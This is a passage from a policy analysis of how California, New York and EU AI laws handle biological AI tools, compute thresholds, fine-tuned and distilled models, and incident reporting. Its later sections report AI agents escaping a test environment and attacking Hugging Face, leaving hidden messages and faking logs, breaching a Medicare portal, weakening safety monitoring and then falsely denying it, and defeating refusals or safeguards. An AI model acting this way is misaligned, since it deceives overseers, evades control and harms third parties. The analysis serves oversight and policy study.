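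Hopkins has a better fallback argument. The guidelines allow for exceptions, so a model that generates no language can still be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 predicts the shapes of proteins, designs new ones and suggests what unknown ones do. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. Even the smallest ESM3 model meets the parameter threshold. The annex of criteria for designating models mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had biology in mind.

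Another recital, however, lists text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible output, and the guidelines exclude models built specifically for "physical systems". The Act doesn't settle whether versatility within one science is enough, and the Commission could reasonably decide either way.

If this argument succeeded, ESM3's provider would have to complete some paperwork but would not have to assess weapons risk. Qureshi and colleagues therefore propose that the Commission designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines, perhaps adding a test of generality within a specialised field. Neither step would require new legislation. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models whether or not they are general, which would take longer but would end the dispute about language. Finally, they suggest using other EU laws, such as the export controls on dual-use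 goods or the proposed Biotech Act.

### How dangerous the specialised models are

The broadest survey of AI-enabled biological tools comes from RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The tools came from eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. The assessors rated each tool's potential for misuse and its maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into one score.

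RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, the highest level of concern, and 15 amber, which calls for a closer look case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. According to Chan and colleagues, eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open-source, and the assessors found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how easy it was to get.

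Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier chatbots but only 1.4% of other biological models. Universities produce most of the models, and few employ anyone to assess weapons risks. But the red ratings are based on what a tool appears able to contribute, and Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools in greater depth. Some may prove less capable than they appear. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that biological foundation models still struggle with cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses.

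Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the candidates they built worked. Chan and colleagues point out that no published study has shown the same for a new human pathogen. A dangerous human virus would need to spread between people, cause serious illness and get past the immune system, and a working phage demonstrates none of these abilities. Later work found that Evo 2's viable phage genomes stayed close to known ones. The experiment does show that a model trained with about a fiftieth of the compute at which SB 53 starts to apply can now design a small working virus.

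### Whether chatbots help novices

Researchers have run trials of general models with human participants, but very few of specialised ones. Chan and colleagues review the main trials. In an early one, OpenAI gave 100 participants questions about creating biological threats. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. GPT-4 helped slightly at most, and the difference could have been due to chance. RAND had teams plan attacks on paper with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

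In a later laboratory trial, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models from mid-2025 on tasks that resembled parts of a virology project. Those with a model were not significantly more likely to complete the tasks, though they got somewhat further. NTI cites another laboratory study in which more of the assisted group finished, but it had too few participants to rule out chance.

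A trial of this size, with about 75 people in each group, can easily miss an effect that matters. Suppose the chatbot doubled the share of novices who finish, from 5% to 10%. The researchers would then expect about four finishers in the unassisted group and seven or eight in the assisted group, a difference that often arises by luck.

Trials done entirely on a computer gave a much clearer result. In a 2026 study of eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with a chatbot were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast suggests that chatbots supply knowledge and analysis well but don't yet replace hands-on laboratory practice. Chan and colleagues cite one analysis that disputes this limit, arguing that people overestimate how hard it is to learn laboratory skills from written instructions.

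General models also do well when tested alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The test does not measure whether anyone could carry out a model's advice. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved 30% of the bioinformatics problems that a panel of experts could not solve. SecureBio, which maintains a dashboard of such results, finds that leading models have passed expert baselines and are still improving.

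Anthropic and OpenAI placed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at equivalent risk levels, according to NTI. Both companies judged that their model could meaningfully help someone with some technical background but could not give expert-level help with new catastrophic weapons. These are the companies' own assessments, though they have little commercial reason to overstate the danger. Neither rating rules out the kind of harm SB 53 covers, since an existing weapon could also kill more than 50 people.

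Laboratory work may also become less of an obstacle. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design and run 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. But such laboratories can so far handle only particular kinds of work, and NTI still regards carrying out the physical work as a significant constraint.

For now, the evidence that AI helps people without much expertise is considerably stronger for large general models, which compute thresholds capture, than for specialised tools. Specialised tools matter more for what an expert might eventually design. Halstead made this distinction when there was less evidence, and the trials broadly support his claim about chatbots. They don't test his claim about specialised tools, because the participants were novices on a short laboratory course rather than experts.

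### When a chatbot runs the specialised tool

A person who lacks the skill to use a protein-design model can ask a general AI agent to use it for them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that combining agents with biological tools may create risks that don't show up when either is tested separately. Biological tools often require users to prepare unusual inputs, write small programs and interpret technical output. An agent can choose the right tool and do much of this work. In a June 2026 RAND evaluation, agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

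In the brief, this lowering of barriers is separate from a rise in the worst harm that experts could cause. An agent might help a skilled team combine several tools and improve a design over many rounds. It might also rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, so restricting the tool might achieve little. Safeguards inside a biological tool may also fail, since experiments suggest that agents can ignore or disable them.

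SB 53 could reach some of these cases. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. Suppose a novice asks an agent built on the invented large chatbot for a new toxin, and the agent chooses a protein-design tool, runs it and explains the results. The novice could not have done any of this alone, so the chatbot's contribution looks material, and its developer should assess the risk in advance. If an expert ran the same tool and asked the chatbot only to tidy a spreadsheet, the exclusion would almost certainly apply.

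Many cases would fall between the two, and the statute doesn't define "materially". A court might ask whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot, or only whether the chatbot made it substantially easier. The second test would cover many more cases.

The exclusion for public information rules out only foundation models as public sources. If a downloadable protein-design model is too narrow to be a foundation model, the developer of the general chatbot could therefore argue in its defence that the toxin design was already available from a public source. This argument seems weak if nobody had generated that design before, and weaker still if the novice couldn't have operated the tool.

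An agent built on the lean start-up's chatbot, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, could run the same tool for the same novice. Even on a generous reading, SB 53 would not have required anyone to assess the risk.

A covered developer could also miss the danger if it tests its chatbot without any tools. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together, and looking for warning signs across a series of actions rather than in single answers. SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to test this way. The European code's definition of biological risk covers any model that makes an attack easier, and has no exclusion for other software.

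### A threshold of 10^23 for biological data

Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. While the order was in force, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* checked which models exceeded the biological threshold. It named one, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations. Over a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

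The same threshold would now cover Evo 2 and the largest ESM3. That improves on SB 53, especially for Evo 2, which anyone can download. The downloadable version of ESM3 would still fall below the threshold by a factor of roughly ten. Lowering the threshold to 10^22 might cover that version, but would also cover ESM-2 and several other widely used research models.

Compliance costs are another difficulty. The computing for a training run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's rate, or several hundred thousand dollars based on Epoch AI's later report. A university laboratory could afford either. A laboratory training models of that size might tolerate a duty to notify the government, but a yearly outside audit could cost more than the model.

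The order's biological threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a large general model could train on a lot of that data without meeting either threshold. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. If these average 300 amino acids each, they come to about 2 trillion tokens. A developer could add all of them to 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text and train a model with 10^25 operations. Only a fifth of the data would be biological, and the training compute would be below the general threshold.

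Training compute also predicts ability less well for biological models than for chatbots. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the gains from scale in biological models as modest or inconsistent, although Biohub found that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems. NTI reports that purpose-built tools still beat large foundation models on specific tasks. Good data seems to be scarcer than computing power. Training compute for biological models grew eight- to tenfold a year up to early 2024. At eightfold growth, the largest training runs would have gone from 6 × 10^23 operations in 2023 to about 4 × 10^25 by 2025, but the largest in Epoch AI's newer database used around 10^24.

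A 10^23 threshold is still useful as a simple first filter for the more versatile biological models. It is a poor guide to which specialised tools are dangerous, because a small model trained on the right data may be the dangerous one.

### Rules based on ability or training data

The risk index offers a partial way around the circularity of rules based on dangerous abilities, because its assessors sorted tools without requiring every developer to test first. RAND is building an observatory that will search for new tools automatically, screen them and pass the worrying ones to experts. A law could require testing only for tools that such a body had flagged. The observatory will also offer developers a calculator for estimating their own model's risk, though RAND says this won't be a safety certificate.

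Like Halstead's literature review, such a screen would come too late for tools that anyone can already download. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* instead recommends managed access, in which developers sort tools by risk and check that users of the riskier ones have a legitimate purpose. Controlling access matters more for these tools than for chatbots. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a request for a weapon, but a protein model usually receives only sequences, shapes and a few keywords, which reveal little about the user's intent.

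Lawmakers could also select models by their training data, which, like compute, a developer knows before training begins. Epoch AI identified the data sets behind 1,009 models and found that 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A scope test based on GISAID would select fewer than 4% of those models. But general protein databases also contain some viral sequences, so lawmakers would have to specify how much dangerous data brings a model into scope.

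The developers of Evo 2 and the downloadable version of ESM3 tried to make their models safer by leaving certain data on viruses and other pathogens out of the training. This protection is limited, since researchers restored some of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further on viral data, though the results were modest. It is unclear how much a model can learn about dangerous organisms from data on their harmless relatives. If it can learn a lot, a rule based on pathogen data would miss capable models and burden public-health researchers for little benefit.

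### Screening DNA orders

Halstead's proposal to screen DNA orders does not depend on resolving these disputes about models. The company that makes the DNA checks the sequence against known hazards and confirms who the customer is.

Screening is voluntary in the United States. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make it compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum also supports screening as a backstop. Its members have an interest in safeguards that other industries pay for, but the argument for screening is still sound, because no safeguard on a chatbot can stop someone who uses a different model.

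Halstead's worry that AI could outpace screening has some support. Most screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Microsoft researchers showed that AI-designed proteins with different sequences but the same function could get past the software then in use. After they responsibly disclosed the flaw, revised tools caught many more of the designs, but the researchers expect that screening will have to keep improving as protein design advances. Analysts quoted by NTI worry that the Senate bill relies too much on similarity and would prefer screening for what a sequence does. That is harder because it requires predicting the function of a sequence nobody has seen before. ESM3 was built for this kind of task.

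Companies are also limited to checking the orders they receive, so Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information between suppliers and building screening into the desktop machines laboratories use to make their own DNA. When NTI published its review in the spring, it was unclear whether Congress would advance the bill within the next 18 months.

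## Do the rules follow copied, modified and distilled models?

Anyone can download and fine-tune a model such as Evo 2 or an open-weight chatbot, and most who do so mean no harm. A law that covers the original model must therefore specify whether an altered copy is a new model and who is responsible for it. Distillation is even harder to regulate, because a developer can reproduce much of a model's ability without copying its weights.

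### SB 1047 and derivatives

SB 1047 would have left most of the responsibility with the original developer. In AGORA's copy of the bill, a *covered model derivative* includes an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't cause a critical harm, and could not have released the model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of one. The developer would also have had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications, such as removing the safeguards or giving the model new tools.

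Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model. At Heim and Koessler's rate, that many operations cost about $21 million.

The bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning both used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, which buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, it left out a copy that someone had made dangerous with $500 of fine-tuning. The Legislature can hardly have intended this. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, since the bill also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm.

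### Whose compute counts under SB 53

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) has no category for derivatives. It counts the computation used in the original training run plus any fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. Biden's executive order was less clear. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned that a developer might have stayed below the order's threshold by improving an old model instead of training a new one.

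SB 53's wording is harder to apply when the preceding model belongs to someone else. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the base model's compute counts, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools, and Harvey, which makes legal software, could build near-frontier products on open-weight models without being covered by the law.

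Suppose the invented large chatbot, which has a trillion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, is open-weight. Three people or companies fine-tune it and offer the result to others:

- A travel company with $2 billion in revenue trains it on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations. This takes 6 × 10^20 operations and costs about $420 in computing.
- A software company, also with $2 billion in revenue, spends $35 million on 5 × 10^25 operations to make it a much better programmer.
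- A hobbyist spends $42 on 6 × 10^19 operations so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

| Rule | Travel company | Software company | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, counting the base model | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| SB 53, not counting the base model | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| SB 1047 | Not a developer | Developer of a new model | Not a developer |
| EU one-third rule | Not a provider | Provider of a new model | Probably not a provider |

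Neither reading of SB 53 works well. If the base model's training compute counts, the travel company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk because it spent $420 on a booking assistant. If it doesn't, the software company is at half the threshold, although training its product took 1.7 × 10^26 operations in total.

The travel company could argue that it isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, a defence that Curl doesn't discuss. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the travel company used almost none. But the definition also refers to the counting rule, which includes the original training run, so a court could decide either way.

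If the base model's compute counts, neither Airbnb nor the state could work out the total, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. California's Department of Technology could recommend this, but the Legislature would have to enact it. The test would exempt the travel company because of its business rather than what it did to the model. The company might still be exempt if it spent $35 million turning the chatbot into an expert hacker. Covering only companies that add a minimum amount of training would separate these two cases more sensibly.

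### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set such a minimum. A company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which is 4 × 10^25 operations for the large chatbot.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. It also reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. For other general-purpose models, the modifier's documentation only has to cover the changes and the new training data.

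The guidelines also cover modifiers that don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier's limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This deals with the problem that Curl raises about Qwen, but it penalises modifiers for another company's secrecy. If the software company couldn't estimate the large chatbot's training compute, its limit would be a twelfth of what it would otherwise be.

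The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether a series of smaller modifications can add up to a third. If the software company adds 10^25 operations every three months, its fifth update takes the total past a third, although no single update comes close.

A more serious weakness is that dangerous modifications can take little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improves a model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute, so they would count fine-tuning above 15%. But in three families of models they examined, fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute and could still have a large effect on particular tasks. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent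 needs help with a narrow task, and may only need the model to stop refusing. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the hobbyist would also cover the travel company, which did ten times as much training.

The one-third figure is only an indication. The European Commission's test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could in principle treat the hobbyist's copy as a new model. However, in its FAQ, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one-third. The hobbyist might also avoid a provider's duties because the Act's definition of placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity.

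Measuring the change in behaviour directly would be better, but there is no established way to do it. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues write that it is hard to decide how much a model's behaviour must change before it counts as a new model. They recommend experiments to test how well measures such as compute and the amount of data predict these changes.

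### Distillation

The usual count of operations used to train a distilled model (the *student*) leaves out those used to train the larger model it learns from (the *teacher*). The student needs far less training because the teacher's answers are much easier to learn from than raw text.

A developer could train an 8-billion-parameter student on 3 trillion tokens of answers from the large chatbot. This would take 1.4 × 10^23 operations, about 1/800 of the teacher's training compute, and cost about $100,000. The student may come close to the teacher on the subjects the answers covered, but it won't match the teacher at everything.

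SB 53 does not appear to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total, since the student is a separate model, not a modification of the teacher. Curl thinks California may need to count it, because a developer could otherwise avoid the law by training a large teacher and releasing only the student. Such a developer would avoid only part of the law. Training the teacher makes it a frontier developer even if it never releases the teacher, and a large developer must have a framework that covers the teacher's internal use. But it would not have to publish a risk assessment when it releases the student, and the student's harms fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires an incident involving a frontier model. If another company bought the teacher's answers and trained the student itself, SB 53 would impose no duties on that company.

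Counting all the teacher's compute would make the rules too broad. Every general-purpose student of the large chatbot would become a frontier model, including one that only summarises messages on a phone. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a compromise that multiplies the student's own compute by up to about ten, to account for the compute saved by distillation. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could then count as 2 × 10^26 and exceed SB 53's threshold. The 8-billion-parameter student would still count as only 1.4 × 10^24, so the compromise helps mainly with large students.

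The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but they count the compute used to generate its answers if the answers aren't publicly accessible. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token, so generating 3 trillion tokens with the large chatbot takes 6 × 10^24 operations. That leaves the student below the EU's 10^25 threshold. If the developer generated ten times as many answers and kept only the best tenth, the guidelines would count the discarded answers too, bringing the total to about 6 × 10^25. If the developer made the answers public, none of that compute would have to count. Whether the law presumes systemic risk could therefore depend on how many answers the developer discarded or whether it published the rest, and neither is a good guide to what the student can do.

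The guidelines count the earlier training compute when a developer builds a model from existing weights, for example by merging two models. In distillation, the teacher model's training compute counts if the developer reuses its weights, but not if the developer trains a new model on its answers.

### New York's distillation tier

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models with computing costs of at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this tier in response to DeepSeek-R1, which had reportedly cost only about $6 million. The final law does not include it.

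The best argument for the tier is that distillation is known to give cheap models the abilities of expensive ones. A developer also knows whether it will be distilling a model, so it could tell before training whether the law would apply. The $5 million minimum would have exempted most universities and hobbyists.

The minimum would also have exempted the 8-billion-parameter student, which cost about $100,000. CSIS objects more broadly that developers may find other ways to make small models powerful, which a law that names only distillation would not cover. It infers that New York's legislators dropped the tier for this reason. Outsiders may also struggle to prove that a developer trained a model on another model's answers. The Reason Foundation cites the $5 million tier as an example of states adopting different rules, and removing it brought New York into line with California.

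Michigan's bill doesn't need to define distillation because it counts a company's total spending on computing. That could cover a company that runs hundreds of experiments to produce one cheap model, but not one that buys the answers it trains its model on.

### How far open-weight models trail

These gaps matter more if models that anyone can modify are nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the difference using an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well.

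China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. The lag grows until someone releases a better open model, so by December 3 it was 93 days for Kimi and 177 for Ergo. Using a different index, Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

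The lag in hacking seems to be somewhat longer. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two earlier open models and estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

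A model six months behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

The lag weakens the argument that frontier models give legislators enough warning. On these estimates, an ability that appears in a public closed model will appear in a model anyone can download and modify within about three to seven months, probably before a new California law could take effect. Companies may get more warning than the public because, as Raschka notes, their private models may have reached the same scores earlier.

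Even with a short lag, some open-weight models may fall within the scope test, because they are very large and their developers may have used more than 10^26 operations. The difficulty is that most of the duties for these models apply before or at release.

### Duties that survive an open release

Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying. A large frontier developer must therefore publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it posts the weights. It must then keep its framework up to date, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to publish another summary unless it deploys a new or substantially modified model itself.

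The reporting duty is weak for open-weight models. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer can't see what people do with copies they run on their own computers. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, but everyone has permission to download the weights of an open-weight model.

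The EU requires more after release. Providers of free and open-source models lose their exemptions from documentation duties if the models pose systemic risk, and they must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. A provider can study modified versions that other people publish, warn the authorities and build better safeguards into its next model. It can also stop distributing the weights, but it can't recall the copies people already have. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce safeguards after people download a model. Even SB 1047 limited its shutdown requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

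For an open-weight model, the most useful duties therefore apply before release. A developer can remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on dangerous subjects and test the result, as an attacker might. SB 1047 would have required a testing procedure that addressed such modifications, while SB 53 lets each company decide whether its framework covers them. Tests that rely on a model's refusals are of little use, and some open models rarely refuse anyway. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit.

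If the tests go badly, the developer can offer the model only through its own service, where it can monitor users and block requests. It can also hold back the weights for a few months while software companies fix the flaws the model can find. The EU's code can require such steps, but under SB 53 the developer can publish its assessment and the weights on the same day.

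## Do the harm definitions catch what has gone wrong?

Copied and distilled models mostly fall outside the scope of these laws. But the best-documented failures of 2026 involved experimental models at large, well-known companies, which lawmakers designed the scope tests to select, so those failures are a fairly direct test of the hazard definitions.

### What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident

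Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The State of California's text defines four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, which "results in death or bodily injury"
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury"
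- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Under SB 53, only deception can be reportable before any harm occurs, and harm is catastrophic only if it exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of a company's best model, the law would not require the company to report the theft until someone was injured as a result.

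Legislators added some of these conditions late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes made to satisfy opponents, including one that limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* contrasted California's law with New York's bill, which at that time required reports of hacking even when serious harm was only possible. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the New York and Illinois laws now use essentially California's definition.

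### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

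At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is clearly right for three of the four kinds of reportable incident. The conduct matched what SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk describes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight by models that had evaded their developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion.

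The deception category is harder to dismiss, because an agent that fakes its logs is arguably deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. SB 53 excludes such deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not whether agents would conceal their actions from its staff. Mission Local overstates the exclusion when it describes the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation.

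The remaining condition concerns increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that the incident meets it because hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack on a real company and falsify the record could do the same to a hospital or a power grid. One could also argue that it doesn't, since the agents were after information about a test and did little damage. The statute doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase, so either reading is possible. METR published its findings on August 26, after Snow had given his answer. Because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, evidence that emerges later could still create a duty to report.

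### The Medicare portal and the weakened monitoring

In June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before notifying the Australian government by email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

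This case probably falls outside all four categories. No injuries have been reported, and nothing made public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. A lower reporting threshold might not have helped Australia much either, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. The state may pass reports on to its own agencies and the federal government, but the statute doesn't mention foreign governments. The 24-hour alert wouldn't have applied, since there is no sign that anyone was in imminent danger.

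In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents working inside the company took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News. These cases are the closest match to the deception category, because the agents were doing ordinary work instead of taking a test. But an agent that openly turns off an alert because it has misread its instructions doesn't deceive anyone. The false denial was deceptive, but it came after the monitoring had been weakened, so it "subverted" the monitoring only if covering up a gap counts as subversion.

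OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A company that can't explain why its agents turned off their monitoring is poorly placed to rule out an increased risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, however, the company is the first to judge whether the risk has increased, and the state may never learn that the question arose.

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Weakened monitoring |
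|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with weights, with injury | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic harm | No, too small | No, too small | No |
| Loss of control, with injury | No injury | No injury | No injury |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable |

There is no public sign that OpenAI reported any of the three to California as a critical safety incident. This is hard to check because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but they will be anonymised and aggregated. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have submitted one. The office must review reports from developers but need not review those from anyone else.

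State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. The vetoed bill's text supports this fairly well. It defined a reportable incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own initiative or because technical controls failed critically, so an incident could qualify without injuring anyone. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack didn't increase the risk of mass casualties, though the hack matched the rest of the definition.

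### The law behind California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. The complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows public officials to act against a *public nuisance*, a condition that harms or endangers the community.

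Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

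Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, since the complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies. But SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size, while a nuisance claim can lead to a court order that changes how the company tests its models.

Criminal law would be difficult to use instead. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and no person at OpenAI appears to have intended this attack.

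The suit gives some support to the argument that a short list of harms is enough because general law can deal with the rest. It also shows why general law is a poor source of early information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If those allegations are true, four months after the hack the state was still trying to find out what had happened. A reporting duty that covered loss of control even when it caused no injury would have required the company to report the incidents without being asked.

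Private groups are using the same unfair competition law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their examples include an agent that filed a false report with the Philadelphia police and another that got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. Neither incident comes close to SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm.

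### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
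- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to require a report, and there is no minimum dollar figure for damage. A provider might also have to report a model that led an employer to discriminate against applicants, which no American frontier law would require.

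Even so, the Hugging Face hack may not qualify as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that it didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also treats cyberattacks as reportable.

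The weakened monitoring fits the EU definition even less well, because every item in that definition requires something bad to have happened. SB 53 is wider on this point, because its deception category covers a model that undermines its developer's controls without hurting anyone, if this demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. It is also doubtful that the breach in Australia fits the EU definition, because it didn't obviously cause serious harm and the EU laws that protect fundamental rights mostly don't cover the Australian government's data.

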